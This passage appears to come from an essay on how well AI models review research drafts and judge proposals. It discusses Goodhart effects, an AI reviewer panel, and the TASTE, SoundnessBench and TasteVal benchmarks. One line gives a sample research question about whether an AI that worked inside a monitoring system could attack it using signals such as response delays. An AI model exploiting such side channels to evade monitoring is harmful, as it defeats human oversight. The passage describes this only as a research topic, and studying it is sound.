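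Rewording the tutoring paper's claim could be the right response to the most serious objection. Its author could replace "tutoring raised marks by eight points" with "pupils who signed up for tutoring gained eight points more than pupils who did not". This needs no new data and makes her claim match her evidence. She could instead add a paragraph saying that motivation is important and that the two groups seemed broadly similar. That might satisfy a reviewer who only checks whether the paper discusses motivation, but her conclusion would still be unsupported.

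Hatzel and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people try to improve their results on it. An AI score might be a fair guide to drafts whose authors have never seen it. But an author who keeps the edits that raise the score and reverses those that lower it also selects for whatever the AI reviewer wrongly rewards.

### A panel that is almost never satisfied

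Revising until the AI has no serious objections may not work either. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 of Wu's own submissions to computer architecture conferences. The submissions came from 12 projects, five of which had more than one submission. For each paper, a program chose ten reviewer personas from a pool of 200, and Claude Opus 4.7 played all ten.

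On average, the panel raised 85% of the concerns in a paper's human reviews. Across all the papers, it raised 96% of the concerns classed as major. These figures are probably generous, because the panel made about 94 comments per paper, partial matches counted as matches, and the same model wrote the comments and judged the matches. On average, about 29 comments per paper matched nothing in the human reviews, though some of them may have been valid.

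The panel's average recommendation was negative for 19 of the 20 papers, including all but one of those that conferences had accepted. It tended to be less negative for the accepted papers, so it could help an author compare two drafts, but it would be almost useless for deciding whether a draft is ready.

In two projects, the share of AI comments labelled major fell only slightly between the first version of the paper and the accepted one. It fell from 43% to 39% in a project accepted on its fourth submission, and from 41% to 38% in one accepted on its second. At 94 comments per paper, the first project's major comments would have fallen from about 40 to 37.

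Wu ran the AI reviews retrospectively, so nobody had revised these papers in response to them. The study therefore can't show whether following the panel's advice would have led to earlier acceptance or satisfied the panel sooner. But an author who waited for the major objections to disappear might still be revising long after the paper was good enough to publish.

One reason is that a model can always generate another general question. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. If a researcher adds a sentence about other towns to the tutoring paper, the next review may contain a question about younger pupils, and the one after that a question about other subjects. Each answer takes up space, and the main comparison could still be unsound.

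Ranking the objections can reduce this problem. Wu's program grouped similar comments and ranked the groups by seriousness and by how many personas had raised them. Half of the human concerns the panel caught appeared in the first six groups. An author could deal with the top few groups, checking whether each objection affects her conclusion, and ignore the rest unless she has time.

She also needs a judge who had no part in the revisions. A second model would be a useful check, because *Review Arcade* did not test whether scores that rose with one model would also rise with another, but models can share the same preferences. It would be better to give a colleague the first and last drafts in random order, without the AI's comments, and ask which one makes the stronger case for its conclusion.

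## Predicting which AI safety proposals experts prefer

A researcher with no colleague free to compare two drafts might ask a model which is better. Often nobody can check the answer for years, if ever, so the most practical test is whether the model agrees with experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applies this test to AI safety proposals. The best model tested agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

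### How the opinions of ten researchers became 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time safety researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. After several rounds of grading and selection, 135 short proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One question was whether an AI that had worked inside a monitoring system could attack it using what it had noticed there, such as response delays.

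Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher, after discussion, scored them at least two points apart with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. These filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

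Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 correct answers, and one of them supplied 38. So a model's score mostly measures how much it agrees with those three, though other researchers' scores provide a check on their preferences.

For that check, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Many pairs combined proposals from different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. In those cases, the team drew one score at random for each proposal and treated the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. The resulting preferences matched the correct answer for 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie.

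The 77% figure depends on some arbitrary choices. It ranged from 70% to 82% when Baig and colleagues varied which pairs the ten-appearance limit removed. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The random draws probably make 77% too low, because one researcher may score more generously than another. But the filters could make it too high, because Baig and colleagues justified the filters by showing that they raised agreement in the same data.

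### Sixty per cent, give or take ten

Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the lowest of the other 18 models scored 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on other tests. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been about even.

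Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, because it did better when it reasoned for longer. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both versions of the task. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also unlikely to be due to chance alone. A rough test gives a p-value of about 0.01, although the test treats the pairs as independent when many of them share a proposal.

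Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite being instructed not to. This consideration seemed to drive 42% of their judgements on same-question pairs and 5% on the others. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A model asked which of two studies best answers an author's question may therefore favour the one that sounds more responsive over the one more worth doing.

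Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points, so it is worth asking for each comparison twice, once in each order. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

Some readers of the study objected that neither people nor models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including a discussion with a colleague, and the models could not search the web. The researchers gave their final scores after this discussion, but the models had no such discussion. The models therefore did worse than people who had discussed the proposals, but they might not do worse than a researcher working alone.

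The choice of proposals may also have put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had graded the candidates at several stages and discarded those it rated lower, so the remaining differences between proposals may be ones that language models tend to miss. For the same reason, an author who has already polished a draft with a model may learn less by asking that model to criticise it.

### What talking to a colleague changed

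Baig and colleagues report that discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. The table uses their data to show the effect of each separately. It covers proposals that answered the same question, before any filtering by the size of the score gap.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
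| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

After discussion alone, agreement fell slightly across all judgements. It rose only among those that researchers made with strong confidence, by nine points, which could easily be chance because the figure comes from 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. If the rise is real, talking to a colleague may have done more to help people recognise which of their opinions to trust than to improve those opinions.

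This gives limited support to using live interlocutors, human or simulated. Nobody in the study talked to a model, and no group spent the extra hour rereading the proposals alone. Greater agreement also does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. However, the study measured agreement with researchers outside the conversation, so two people could not raise the figure just by giving way to each other.

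A language model sorted the disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. A simulated interlocutor could plausibly correct both. But another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of importance, feasibility and novelty. A simulated interlocutor can state the opposing view on such questions, but it can't settle them by pointing to a passage in the text.

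### Judging whether a design can work

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used many more proposals and asked a narrower question, whether the experiments planned to test a hypothesis could support the intended conclusion. This is closer to what the tutoring paper's author needs to know, because her comparison would have been unsound whatever the marks were.

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR and kept those whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness. They called a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and discarded those in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. Twelve models judged the resulting 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

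With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals. Ho and colleagues then told them to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified. The false approval rate fell to 19.9%, but the models recognised only 36.2% of the sound proposals, down from 91.8%.

The likelihood ratio of a rejection shows how much less informative rejections became under the harsh prompt. The table gives the rejection rates for four of the models, the average rates for all 12, and the ratios calculated from these rates.

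| Model | Ordinary prompt: unsound / sound rejected | Ratio | Harsh prompt: unsound / sound rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% / 2.8% | 10.1 | 72.2% / 33.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% / 5.2% | 7.2 | 94.4% / 81.2% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% / 3.9% | 6.7 | 89.1% / 64.1% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% / 25.4% | 2.5 | 100% / 100% | 1.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% / 8.2% | 3.2 | 80.1% / 63.8% | 1.3 |

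On the average figures, a rejection under the ordinary prompt would raise a reader's estimated chance of a flaw from 50% to 76%, while a rejection under the harsh prompt would raise it only to 56%. GPT-5.4 rejected everything when told to be harsh, so it would presumably have rejected both the original tutoring study and the lottery version.

The harsh prompt did help Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 72% of the unsound proposals and still approved two-thirds of the sound ones, a better overall balance than with the ordinary prompt. An author who would rather investigate several false alarms than run one bad experiment might reasonably choose the harsh prompt. For most authors, though, a rejection under the ordinary prompt deserves more attention than one under the harsh prompt. An approval under the ordinary prompt deserves very little attention, because on average it lowers a 50% suspicion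 that a proposal is unsound only to 45%.

The labels are imperfect because ICLR's reviewers had read the complete papers. A reviewer might have marked down a good plan because the researchers carried it out badly, which a model that saw only the plan could not have known. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher judging each proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The tendency to approve also persisted in a system that could consult published research, so the lack of web search may not be the main reason for the poor results in TASTE either. However, the models Ho and colleagues tested are older than the best ones in TASTE.

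### Importance and errors

Choosing the better of two proposals takes a different skill from finding a flaw in one, because the judge has to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty against one another. The scoring guide for TASTE included an instruction to the researchers not to penalise fixable problems, such as a poor choice of dataset, which a critic could easily point out. To find the main flaw in the tutoring paper, a critic only has to notice that the pupils chose whether to join. The author can check that objection against her own records, but she has no way to check a verdict that her study matters less than one on class sizes.

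The two tasks also demand different levels of accuracy. Picking the better of two proposals half the time is no better than tossing a coin, but a list of 20 objections can save a paper even if only 3 are valid, provided the author can tell which 3. Near-chance scores on TASTE are therefore a good reason not to let a model choose a research project, but weak evidence about its ability to find errors. The AI reviewers at STOC, ICML and AAAI found many errors in proofs and experiments, though AAAI's commenters considered its AI reviewer a poor judge of importance.

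SoundnessBench falls between the two tasks because it concerns flaws, but its main results count only the verdict. A model might describe the flaw in its explanation and still approve the proposal, similar to how the AI reviewers in *PaperAnchor* quoted planted errors but barely lowered their scores.

Other recent tests suggest that models can be good at designing research without being good at choosing it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate program ran. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, using computing an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each problem was fixed in advance, and the model could learn from each result before designing the next experiment. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall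 and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The division is less clear in some tests. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals based on the research literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. The comparison measures how well a model anticipates researchers' choices, and an approach that nobody took in 2026 could still be good.

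The tutoring paper's author can separate the two kinds of question. She might ask the critic whether anything besides tutoring could explain the eight-point gain, and ask people who run schools whether the answer would change what they do.
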